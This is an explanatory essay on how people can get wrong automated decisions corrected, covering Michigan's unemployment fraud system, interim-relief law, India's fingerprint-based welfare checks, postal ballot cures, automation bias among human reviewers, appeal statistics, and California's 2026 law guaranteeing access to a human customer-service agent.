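In most of the cases it reversed, the state concluded that claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. They still owed the overpayment, but not the penalty, which could be up to four times as much.

The state reversed some fraud findings without establishing what had happened. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases involving staff. In 72 percent of them, the only evidence was the averaged quarterly wage, and reviewers dropped the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many didn't. Some of these claimants may have been working, but the agency had accused them of deliberate fraud without knowing whether they had earned anything in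 the weeks in question, which was itself a serious error. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant.

### Which steps Michigan missed

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested on time through its website. A hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was still undecided. In September the agency finally read the information he had sent and declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

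| Step | What Michigan did |
|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Collected money from some people before deciding their protests |
| Review the case | Finished its full review in August 2017, almost four years after MiDAS started |
| Update every record | Sent some new decisions to addresses it had reason to think were out of date |
| Reverse the consequences | Began refunding more than $20.8 million |
| Compensate | Paid a settlement in 2024 to a small share of those accused |
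| Correct the cause | Ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later ordered a new computer system |

The lack of interim relief was the most damaging omission, because such relief would have protected people from every later delay. Pausing collection would also have cost the state little. Many of the accused were no longer receiving benefits, so the state would only have had to wait for money it believed it was owed.

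Compensation took longest. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the case reached the state's highest court twice before it ended. In 2019 the court ruled that the time limit for suing started on the day the agency first took a person's money. According to Legal News, this limited the class to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. The agency had begun collecting from Kristen Mendyk, one of the five federal claimants, in May 2014. Under that rule she was too late, although she says she didn't learn of the fraud findings until 2017.

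In 2022 the court had to decide whether anyone could claim damages. The state argued that claimants already had a remedy because the unemployment law let them appeal. Four of the seven justices disagreed, reasoning that an appeal could correct a benefits decision but could not compensate someone for losing property without a fair chance to respond. Two of the three dissenting justices thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and would have refused damages under it.

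The parties settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused of* (2024). That averages $6,250 each before legal fees, and their lawyer said they would all receive more than they had lost. They were about 6 percent of the 49,910 people in the state's review. Many of the others had never paid anything, so the settlement probably compensated a larger share of those who had lost money.

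The five federal claimants did worse. The district court found "strong evidence" that MiDAS had failed to give people basic legal protections, but it refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone accused, because some people had never received a notice, others had ignored one, and the amount of human involvement varied. A class action is an efficient remedy when a computer repeats the same mistake, but it is harder to bring when one system fails people in several ways. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ended the remaining claims against two agency supervisors, ruling that they had not violated clearly established law.

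Michigan hadn't fully corrected the cause either. Its unemployment agency later faced a second lawsuit, from people who said it had told them to repay pandemic benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals. More than 23,000 people were affected, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic era class action* (2025). A judge approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025, as reported in Ferguson's *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (2025). By then, trained staff had been making the fraud decisions for almost ten years, so putting people back in charge had not been enough to guarantee relief from repayment while a challenge was pending.

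### Three rules for interim relief

American law has required interim relief for some benefits since 1970. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, welfare recipients challenged New York City's practice of stopping payments after a written review and offering a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the hearing had to come before payments stopped. Recipients must know the reasons in advance and be able to appear in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must base the decision on the evidence and explain it. The majority reasoned that people who depend on welfare for food and rent can't wait for a later hearing, and will struggle to fight their case once the money has stopped.

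Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits. It said judges should weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Roughly, the test is whether a safeguard reduces the chance of error by more than its cost divided by the person's loss from an error. Suppose a hearing costs $400 and cuts the risk of a wrong decision from 20 to 10 percent. It is worth holding if a wrong decision would cost the claimant more than $4,000. Courts don't do this calculation, and it leaves out the value of being heard, but it helps explain why the court decided the two cases differently. The court thought a disabled worker would usually lose less than a welfare recipient,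 because disability benefits don't depend on poverty and a worker who won would receive back pay. It also thought a hearing would prevent fewer errors in disability cases, because the evidence was mostly medical reports.

The weak point in this reasoning is its reliance on back pay. The court knew that a worker at the time could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its Regulation E, a bank customer has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an error in it, such as a withdrawal she didn't make. The bank then has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days in total, but only if it gives her provisional credit, which means putting the disputed money back in her account within those ten business days and letting her use it. The bank can hold back up to $50 of this credit if it has reason to believe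 that someone made the transfer without her permission.

If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it finds none, it can take the credit back, but it must tell the customer and keep honouring her cheques and scheduled payments for five business days. The limits are longer in some cases. The bank has 20 business days to give the credit on a new account, and 90 days to investigate errors involving new accounts, foreign transfers or debit card purchases in shops.

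This rule is well designed because the bank controls how long the investigation takes and bears the cost of delay. If it wants to avoid lending the customer money, it can finish within ten business days. A similar rule in Michigan would have protected Bauserman's refund, which the agency took more than five months after he protested. But ten business days is too long for someone whose rent is due on Friday, and the bank rule generally doesn't cover customers tricked by a fraudster into making the transfer themselves.

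### The case against paying first

Interim relief costs money, and some of it goes to people who aren't entitled to it. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 claimants as ineligible, each receiving $300 a week. It is right about 300 of them, and reviews take eight weeks. If it keeps paying everyone, the 300 receive $720,000 that they shouldn't. If it later recovers half, it loses $360,000, plus the cost of the reviews. If it stops paying everyone, the 700 who are entitled go without $1.68 million until their reviews finish.

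Cutting the review to two weeks would reduce the agency's loss to $90,000, so faster reviews make interim relief much cheaper. Slow reviews also give people a reason to file hopeless appeals to keep the payments coming. An agency can discourage this by making those who lose repay the money, but honest claimants may then refuse payments they need for fear of debt.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, raised another objection, that if governments can't quickly remove people from welfare, they will investigate applicants more thoroughly before admitting them, and people in real need will wait longer for their first payment. The risk is real, because interim relief protects existing payments and applicants have none. A deadline for first decisions could limit that risk.

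Critics can also point to Michigan's own record. The same unemployment agency paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters during the pandemic, Bridge Michigan reports, and an audit in December 2023 found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes. An agency can reasonably require proof that a claimant is alive and is who she says she is before it keeps paying her, but an identity check can also wrongly exclude people.

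### India's fingerprint checks

Two large randomised studies in India measured the effects of stricter identity checks on welfare. The first, *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016), evaluated cards that stored people's fingerprints. The state of Andhra Pradesh used the cards to pay pensions and wages from a public employment program. Officials had been stealing some of the money, often by reporting work that nobody had done.

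The researchers assigned 112 subdistricts by lottery to receive the cards early and 45 to receive them more than two years later, in an area with about 19 million people. They compared official payment records with what households said they had received. Households in the early group earned 24 percent more from the employment program, although the government spent no more on it. Leakage, the share of money that didn't reach the people it was meant for, fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 percent. For pensions it fell by 2.8 points, or 47 percent.

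Theft fell, with no sign that fewer people could get their benefits. The share of households that found work through the program rose by 7.1 percentage points, and pension enrolment didn't change. After two years, only about half of payments used the cards, partly because people without one could still collect cash from the same village agent, who checked their papers and recorded the payment by hand. In villages that had switched to the new system, people without cards saved as much time collecting their wages as people with cards, about 33 minutes each time.

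Muralidharan and colleagues at first saw the manual route as a loophole. It may have let some false claims continue, but they came to suspect it was also an important reason the new system didn't exclude legitimate claimants.

Jharkhand, another Indian state, fared much worse when it introduced fingerprint checks at the shops that distribute subsidised food. It allowed some exceptions, such as where machines had no signal, but had no general manual route like Andhra Pradesh's. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the reform in two stages. The state first introduced the checks in randomly chosen subdistricts. The checks alone didn't measurably reduce leakage, and people who had not already linked an identity number to their ration card received about 10 percent less food.

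In the second stage, the state used the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Corruption fell, but shops that had less grain than the records implied passed some of the cuts on to their customers. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidised food |
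| If the fingerprint check wasn't possible | Payment by hand | Limited exceptions |
| Leakage | Down 41 percent for wages and 47 percent for pensions | Fell only after the state changed grain deliveries |
| Exclusion | None detected overall | 1.5 to 2 million people lost access at some point |

The studies can't establish that the manual route accounts for the whole difference. Each compared places with and without a reform in one state, and neither randomly assigned a manual route. Other differences between the programs could also explain part of the gap. Andhra Pradesh's program was unusually well run, and it changed who handed out the money as well as how people proved their identity. Jharkhand's second stage, which did much of the harm, was not randomised and had no equivalent in Andhra Pradesh. A direct test would use the same checks everywhere and offer payment by hand in half of the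 places, chosen at random.

Even so, the Andhra Pradesh result is good evidence that a government can reduce theft substantially without making a fingerprint compulsory.

### Rejected postal ballots

A voter whose postal ballot has a problem needs a remedy before officials finish counting. In the United States, she normally signs the return envelope, and staff or software compare her signature with one on file. If the signatures don't match, many states let her "cure" the ballot. Officials contact her by post, phone or email, and they count the ballot once she confirms it is hers by sending a new signature or other identification.

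Deadlines for fixing a rejected signature vary by state. In the 2024 general election, Florida voters had until two days after election day, Arizona voters had five days and Nevada voters had a week. If officials rejected a signature on election day and sent a letter that took three days to arrive, a Nevada voter could still respond, but a Florida voter would get it a day too late. A text message would give both of them time if the office had a current phone number. Checking each envelope as it arrives also helps, because people who mail their ballots early may then have weeks to fix a rejected signature.

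Officials rejected about 1.2 percent of the postal ballots that voters returned in 2024, or more than half a million, according to the US Election Assistance Commission. That total includes ballots that arrived too late, a problem voters can't fix. On election day in Nevada, voters still had to confirm their signatures on more than 13,000 ballots.

Rejection figures don't show how many ballots the cure process rescues. Suppose one county questions 1,000 signatures and 600 of the voters respond in time, while another questions 400 and none respond. Both counties report 400 rejections, although the first rescued 60 percent of its questioned ballots. To judge a cure process, the public needs to know how many voters officials contacted, how many responded and how many responded too late.

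Some voters are more likely to need the process than others. According to the White House, signature-matching software works less well for people with disabilities, people with short or hyphenated names, and people who have changed their names. Nevada's secretary of state suggested in 2024 that many young people have no consistent signature because they rarely sign anything by hand. Washington State's auditor found that officials in the 2020 election rejected Black voters' ballots at four times the rate of white voters' ballots, but found no evidence of bias in how staff reviewed them. A county could therefore apply the same standard to everyone and still reject far more ballots from some groups, particularly if those voters are harder to reach. Publishing cure rates by age and area would help show where extra phone calls or home visits would be most useful.

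### Losses that a later payment can't repair

Once officials have certified a result, they can't add a ballot that they wrongly rejected. A court might award the voter damages, but her vote would still not count, and courts very rarely order a new election.

Back pay can also come too late to undo the harm caused by stopping someone's payments. When George Eldridge lost his case over disability payments in 1976, his family had already lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, according to Justice William Brennan's dissent. Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay could have replaced the furniture, but it would not necessarily have recovered the house.

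Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, and her debts included the unemployment agency's claim. The court discharged her debts in January 2017, and about three weeks later the agency overturned its finding of fraud. The ruling doesn't establish that the accusation caused her bankruptcy. A Chapter 7 bankruptcy like hers can stay on a credit report for ten years, and the agency had no power to remove it.

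The Michigan settlement set aside additional money for people who had suffered a traumatic life event because of a false accusation. In *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state's attorney general acknowledged that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced". The size of a disputed payment is a poor guide to which cases risk lasting hardship, but an appeal form could ask for the date of any eviction hearing so that staff can handle those cases first.

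## Whether reviewers catch and correct errors

An appeal helps a claimant only if the reviewer notices the mistake, is willing to overrule the automated system, and has the power to put the new decision into effect. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, reviewers correct only about half of the mistakes that reach them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

### The case against relying on reviewers

Critics think the real figure is often much lower, and that a weak reviewer can be worse than none. For example, an agency that can't afford enough staff to decide every case might buy a program and ask its remaining staff to check the output. They might have a minute or two per case, see only the data the program used, and have to justify disagreements to a manager but not agreements. They would then approve nearly everything, including mistakes. The agency could tell the public that a person made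 the decision, so it would feel less pressure to fix the program, and it could blame the reviewer when a mistake came to light.

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require, and the promise of checking lets agencies and vendors adopt faulty algorithms while avoiding responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do their job. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could proceed. A democratic vote on every payroll program would be impractical, but the demand for evidence is reasonable, because an agency that has never measured how many errors its reviewers miss doesn't know whether their review is a safeguard.

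*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but so did the control room's designers and the managers who ignored a filter that kept clogging.

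A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors didn't charge the company. Federal investigators had also faulted Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers watched the road. The EDPS recommends asking why the system let a warning go unanswered, instead of why one person failed to answer it.

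Its 2025 paper lists 12 false assumptions about human oversight, each with an example. Five of them concern what a reviewer needs.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can override the system | Polish job advisers could change a program's classification of job seekers, but they had too much work, and some managers discouraged or banned changes |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores for the risk of domestic violence |
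| Explanations help reviewers spot errors | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with a simple explanation led to worse choices of antidepressant |
| Reviewers want to protect the people affected | Australian welfare staff issued automated debt notices without proper checks because managers set targets for volume |
| Reviewers can make up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge unsafe cancer treatments that IBM's Watson recommended |

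These examples are good evidence that each assumption can fail, but they can't show how often, because the EDPS chose them as failures.

### Afraid to overrule

Reviewers with enough skill and information to correct an error may still be too afraid to do so. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, doctors did not help a patient because they were afraid to override software that had mixed up her records with her dog's.

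Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes the case of Kathryn, a graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful condition. She went to hospital in July 2020 and received opioids through a drip. On the fourth day, a member of staff told her she would get no more because of high scores in her chart. The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a report from NarxCare, a program that uses state prescription records to score people's risk of misusing drugs.

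Kathryn then worked out the probable cause. Vets had prescribed opioids and sedatives for her two sick rescue dogs under her name, which in the program's data looked like one patient collecting large doses from many doctors. The hospital had therefore cut her off before she could explain, so its staff lacked information as well as courage. Asking her about the unfamiliar prescriptions might have solved the problem in a minute.

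The company behind NarxCare says a score isn't meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis, so the doctors had the authority to ignore it. But in most states, doctors who don't check the prescription records risk losing their licence, and prosecutors can charge doctors who prescribe more than their peers or who prescribe to patients with high scores. Another patient, Elizabeth Amirault, recalled that a nurse practitioner in Indiana told her in 2022 her score was too high for him to give her any narcotics, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*.

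A little arithmetic shows how lopsided blame can defeat a competent reviewer. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong, A the penalty a reviewer expects for agreeing with a wrong result, and B the penalty for overruling a right one. A reviewer who cares only about penalties overrules the machine when pA > (1 − p)B, or

**p > B ÷ (A + B)**

If the penalties for wrongly overruling the system and wrongly following it are equal, the reviewer acts on the more likely answer. If the penalty for wrongly overruling is nine times as large, the reviewer has to be more than 90 percent sure that the system is wrong before overruling it. A doctor who is 80 percent sure that a score is wrong would still follow it, and better training wouldn't change that.

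### How often people follow wrong advice

Other reviewers don't notice the error. Automation bias can be very large in experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. Hospitals would probably stop using a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time, so these figures don't carry over directly to practice.

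Training doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent for their reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with flawed advice, since the average includes three cases where both groups had sound advice. But part of it may come from good advice helping the comparison group, rather than bad advice harming the other doctors' reasoning.

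Time pressure seems to make people rely more on a machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then saw the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. Half of these switches happened under the countdown, and those estimates missed the truth by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 points without it. Experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate under the countdown, whether or not that estimate was good.

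The 7 percent figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the risk when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Some of the changes may not have been due to the AI, because people estimating the same image twice sometimes change their minds anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI. The countdown was also an artificial kind of pressure, since a pathologist at work is more likely to have a long queue of cases, which may affect judgement differently.

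In the same experiment, the AI cut the experts' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2 with the countdown running, which shows why hospitals want these tools. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after they saw correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. At those rates, the feedback improves overall accuracy if it is right more than 26 percent of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). For students, who gained 13 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, it has to be right more than 42 percent of the time. This calculation treats a missed cancer as no worse than any other error.

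Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little incentive to check carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine tested online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on subjects they knew nothing about. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists and pathologists are counterexamples, but incentives probably explain a good part of the problem. If so, an agency that pays reviewers by the case encourages them to miss errors.

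### Checking advice and hearing a complaint

Nearly all of these experiments test people who see a machine's advice while making a decision. Someone reviewing a complaint, by contrast, knows that somebody objects and usually knows why. The reviewer may also have new documents and can often take longer. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends partly on how detectable they are. A complaint such as "those are my dog's prescriptions" makes an error much easier to detect.

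Complaints also contain a higher proportion of errors, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Errors are just as rare for a clerk who sees one bad decision in a hundred, but they may make up closer to half of the cases for a clerk who handles complaints.

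Green applies the evidence about advice to reviews after the decision. This is a guess, because reviewing a complaint is a different task, but it is plausible. The reviewer usually sees the original result and may give it too much weight. She may also work for the agency that made the mistake, and hear so many hopeless complaints that she stops expecting a good one. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers real complaints with known answers, showing the machine's decision to a random half of the reviewers, and comparing the two groups' results.

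Michigan's unemployment fraud cases suggest that a second review can be much better at catching errors than the first. Investigators who applied the program's own rules let through many errors that later reviewers, who were looking for mistakes, corrected.

### What reversal rates measure

Reviewers often reverse decisions on appeal. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private form of US public health insurance for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. According to the health research group KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of those refusals, and 81.7 percent of those appeals at least partly succeeded. The figures don't separate refusals that software had recommended from those that staff made alone.

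In spring 2020, YouTube sent many of its moderators home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without human review. It took down more than 11 million videos from April to June. Users appealed about 3 percent of the removals, and YouTube restored about half of those videos, up from about a quarter in the previous three months.

None of these percentages is the error rate for all decisions. In the Medicare figures, successful appeals amount to 9.6 percent of refusals (0.117 × 0.817). Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the appeals alone show only that the error rate among refusals was between 9.6 percent, if every unappealed refusal was correct, and 98 percent, if every unappealed refusal was wrong.

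Patients are more likely to appeal when their doctor thinks the insurer has made an obvious mistake, which pushes the share of appealed denials that are reversed above the insurer's overall error rate. Sick, busy or frightened people may give up even when they are right. Michigan withdrew most of its fraud accusations against people who had never appealed.

In 2023, plaintiffs suing the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that a program for predicting how long patients need nursing care had an error rate above 90 percent, because more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If so, the reversal rate reflects about two people in a thousand and is almost no evidence of the error rate for the other 998, which could be very different. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

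An insurer could estimate its overall error rate by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If it reviewed 400 and found 40 wrong, the error rate among unappealed refusals would be about 10 percent, give or take 3 points. Including the successful appeals would bring the overall error rate to about 18 percent. That is far below the 82 percent of appeals that succeeded, but almost twice the minimum, which counts only successful appeals as errors.

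A reversal can also be a mistake. In Psyche, the law professor Aziz Huq imagines wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved and persuading fallible people to raise them. Suppose an exam board gives 50 of 1,000 students a grade that is too low. A hundred students appeal, but only ten of them have a wrong grade. Reviewers correct nine of those grades, but they also raise 18 of the 90 correct ones. The board reports a reversal rate of 27 percent, even though the appeals increased the number of wrong grades from 50 to 59.

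### Testing and protecting reviewers

Organisations can measure whether their reviewers catch errors by planting errors for them to find. In airport screening, Threat Image Projection software adds a fictional weapon to an X-ray at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, partly because the tests keep reviewers alert. An agency could add invented claims with known errors to a clerk's queue, as long as it removed them before they triggered a payment or penalty.

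Planted errors also help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and find 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors and they missed ten. This estimate of missed errors is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, which is likely because people can only plant kinds of mistake they already know about.

The EDPS also suggests having people judge a case before they see the machine's answer, to reduce automation bias. The radiography experiment suggests this doesn't fully work, since participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy. A safer version keeps the reviewer's first answer on record and sends disagreements to a second person. For the most serious cases, two people can decide without seeing each other's answers. This takes more staff, and reviewers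 who never see the machine's answer lose its help when it is right. It suits an appeal better than an emergency.

Reviewers also need protection when they overrule a machine in good faith, which means lowering B in the formula above. A hospital could promise not to discipline a doctor who ignores a score and writes down why, although it can't make that promise on behalf of a prosecutor or a licensing board. Most of the evidence for this comes from places that lacked such protection, such as the Polish job centres, and nobody seems to have tested the promise itself.

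Protection won't help if reviewers don't want to correct the error. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals. The participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An independent reviewer might behave differently, but one whose job depends on the company has the same motive as the people whose decision she is reviewing.

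Publishing the results would make these weaknesses harder to hide. The White House text calls for publishing the outcomes of human review as well as the waiting times. Because YouTube published its figures, outsiders could see that appeals succeeded twice as often once software had taken over more of the work. But a low reversal rate can mean either that the first decisions are good or that the reviewers approve everything. In Spain, police accepted a program's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95 percent of cases, which could reflect either trust in a good tool or automation bias. Organisations should publish reversal rates together with the results of planted errors and random samples, and the time each review took. Research has not yet shown that publication makes reviewers more accurate.

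### When a second program may do better

When people are too rushed to check a machine's advice properly, it may be better to have another machine check it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives some support for this. In its trial, 72 doctors were each given six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings of the advice by three AI models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and the doctors still made the final decision.

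The gain may come mostly from directing people's attention. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a hurried clerk who checks them all catches eight errors. A second program flags 14 of the wrong decisions and 49 of the right ones. If the clerk spends the same hours on only those 63 cases, she has about 16 times as long for each. If she then catches nine in ten of the flagged errors, she corrects about 13. No one reviews the six errors that weren't flagged, so the people affected still need a way to complain.

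Huq goes further and rejects a general right to a human decision. He considers whether human decisions are more accurate across a population, whether people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, whether machines do too little to treat people as individuals, and whether machine decisions harm others. He concludes that none of these concerns justifies a general right. He would instead give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine, and have reviews examine the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports his position by arguing that people should have a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

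This is a strong argument against sending every decision to a person by default, but it is weaker when the machine has stopped working or someone has a specific reason to think its decision is wrong. Even a well-calibrated machine is wrong in a fifth of the cases where it is 80 percent confident. Improving the machine may help next year's claimants, but that is too late for people who need the money for rent now.

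A second program also can't correct an error if neither program has the information needed to do so. The two may make the same mistakes, as the supposedly independent versions of one program did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Every program reading Michigan's prescription records would have found the same opioids under Kathryn's name. One might have flagged the doses as strange, but somebody would still have had to ask her who was taking the pills.

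## What the law requires, and how fast

People harmed by an automated system may have a legal right to reach a person, to have a person review the decision, or to have someone stop the system. These rights solve different problems. A worker whose pay has stopped gains little from reaching a clerk in three minutes if the clerk can't change anything, and a review that takes a month may come too late.

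### California's fifteen minutes

On 28 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609). *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) quotes him as promising "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots". The act applies from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

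The enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide. During business hours, such a business must give Californian customers a simple way to ask for a person, such as a menu option or a spoken request. It must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes
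- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect

Pharmacies can instead return the call within one business hour. Once a customer reaches someone, the business must try to keep each further hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. Emails, web forms and voicemails don't trigger the 15-minute limit, and no business has to open a new phone line.

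The appointment option makes the limit much looser than the headlines suggest. If a company answers its phones only from Monday to Friday, a customer who asks for help at 5 p.m. on Friday could get an appointment for 5 p.m. on Monday, three days later. A customer whose problem starts on Saturday may have nobody to ask until Monday morning.

The act exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, lines that serve only other businesses or employees, and telephone and water services that comply with the state's existing rules for them. It also does not cover free services. It applies only to private businesses, so a similar law in Michigan would not have helped people whom the state's unemployment agency accused of fraud.

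A business doesn't break the law if an emergency or unforeseen event makes compliance impossible. The law expressly includes power emergencies and outages of computer or telephone systems, and doesn't limit the exemption to outages that someone else caused. Some exemption is reasonable because no company can answer calls on a dead phone system, but this one can lift the deadline when several systems fail at once, which is when customers most need it.

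Only a public prosecutor can sue. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For the smallest business the act covers, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of annual revenue. The act doesn't specify whether each missed call is a separate violation. If so, 1,000 missed calls could cost almost $10 million. But a business satisfies the good-faith test by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait isn't necessarily a violation.

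### How five minutes became fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur first proposed a five-minute limit, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Lawmaker Proposes Guaranteed Access to Human Customer Service*. The March version would also have capped each hold at five minutes and the total at ten, and required large online businesses to offer phone support.

Amendments on 14 April changed five minutes to fifteen, raised the cap on total hold time to an hour, and required only a good-faith effort. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill two days later. Its analysis, *Customer service chatbots* (2026), described the changes as "significantly reducing the compliance burden". The full Assembly then passed the bill 56 to 16. By late June, lawmakers had added the appointment option. They added the pharmacy rule and the explicit exemption for outages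 later.

Several other protections were dropped. The March version would have required businesses to keep a process for complaints from people who couldn't reach anyone. The April version would have entitled customers to an estimate of their wait and a choice of text, email or phone. An estimate costs a company very little, and it would have helped customers with urgent problems decide whether to wait or look for help elsewhere.

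Customers seem to want something faster than 15 minutes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16 percent of them, or 13 percent of all respondents, would wait 11 minutes or more. The survey didn't cover emergencies, when people might wait much longer because they have no choice. A bill published by the New York State Senate would let callers reach a person within five minutes of the start of the call, the limit California dropped.

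### The case for and against the limit

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that represents call-centre staff, sponsored the California bill. The union argued that chatbots trap customers in loops of scripted answers, and that being unable to reach a service may put people's health or jobs at risk. A coalition of unions gave the example of a patient who can't get through to a pharmacist. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026) also cited utility accounts and travel arrangements.

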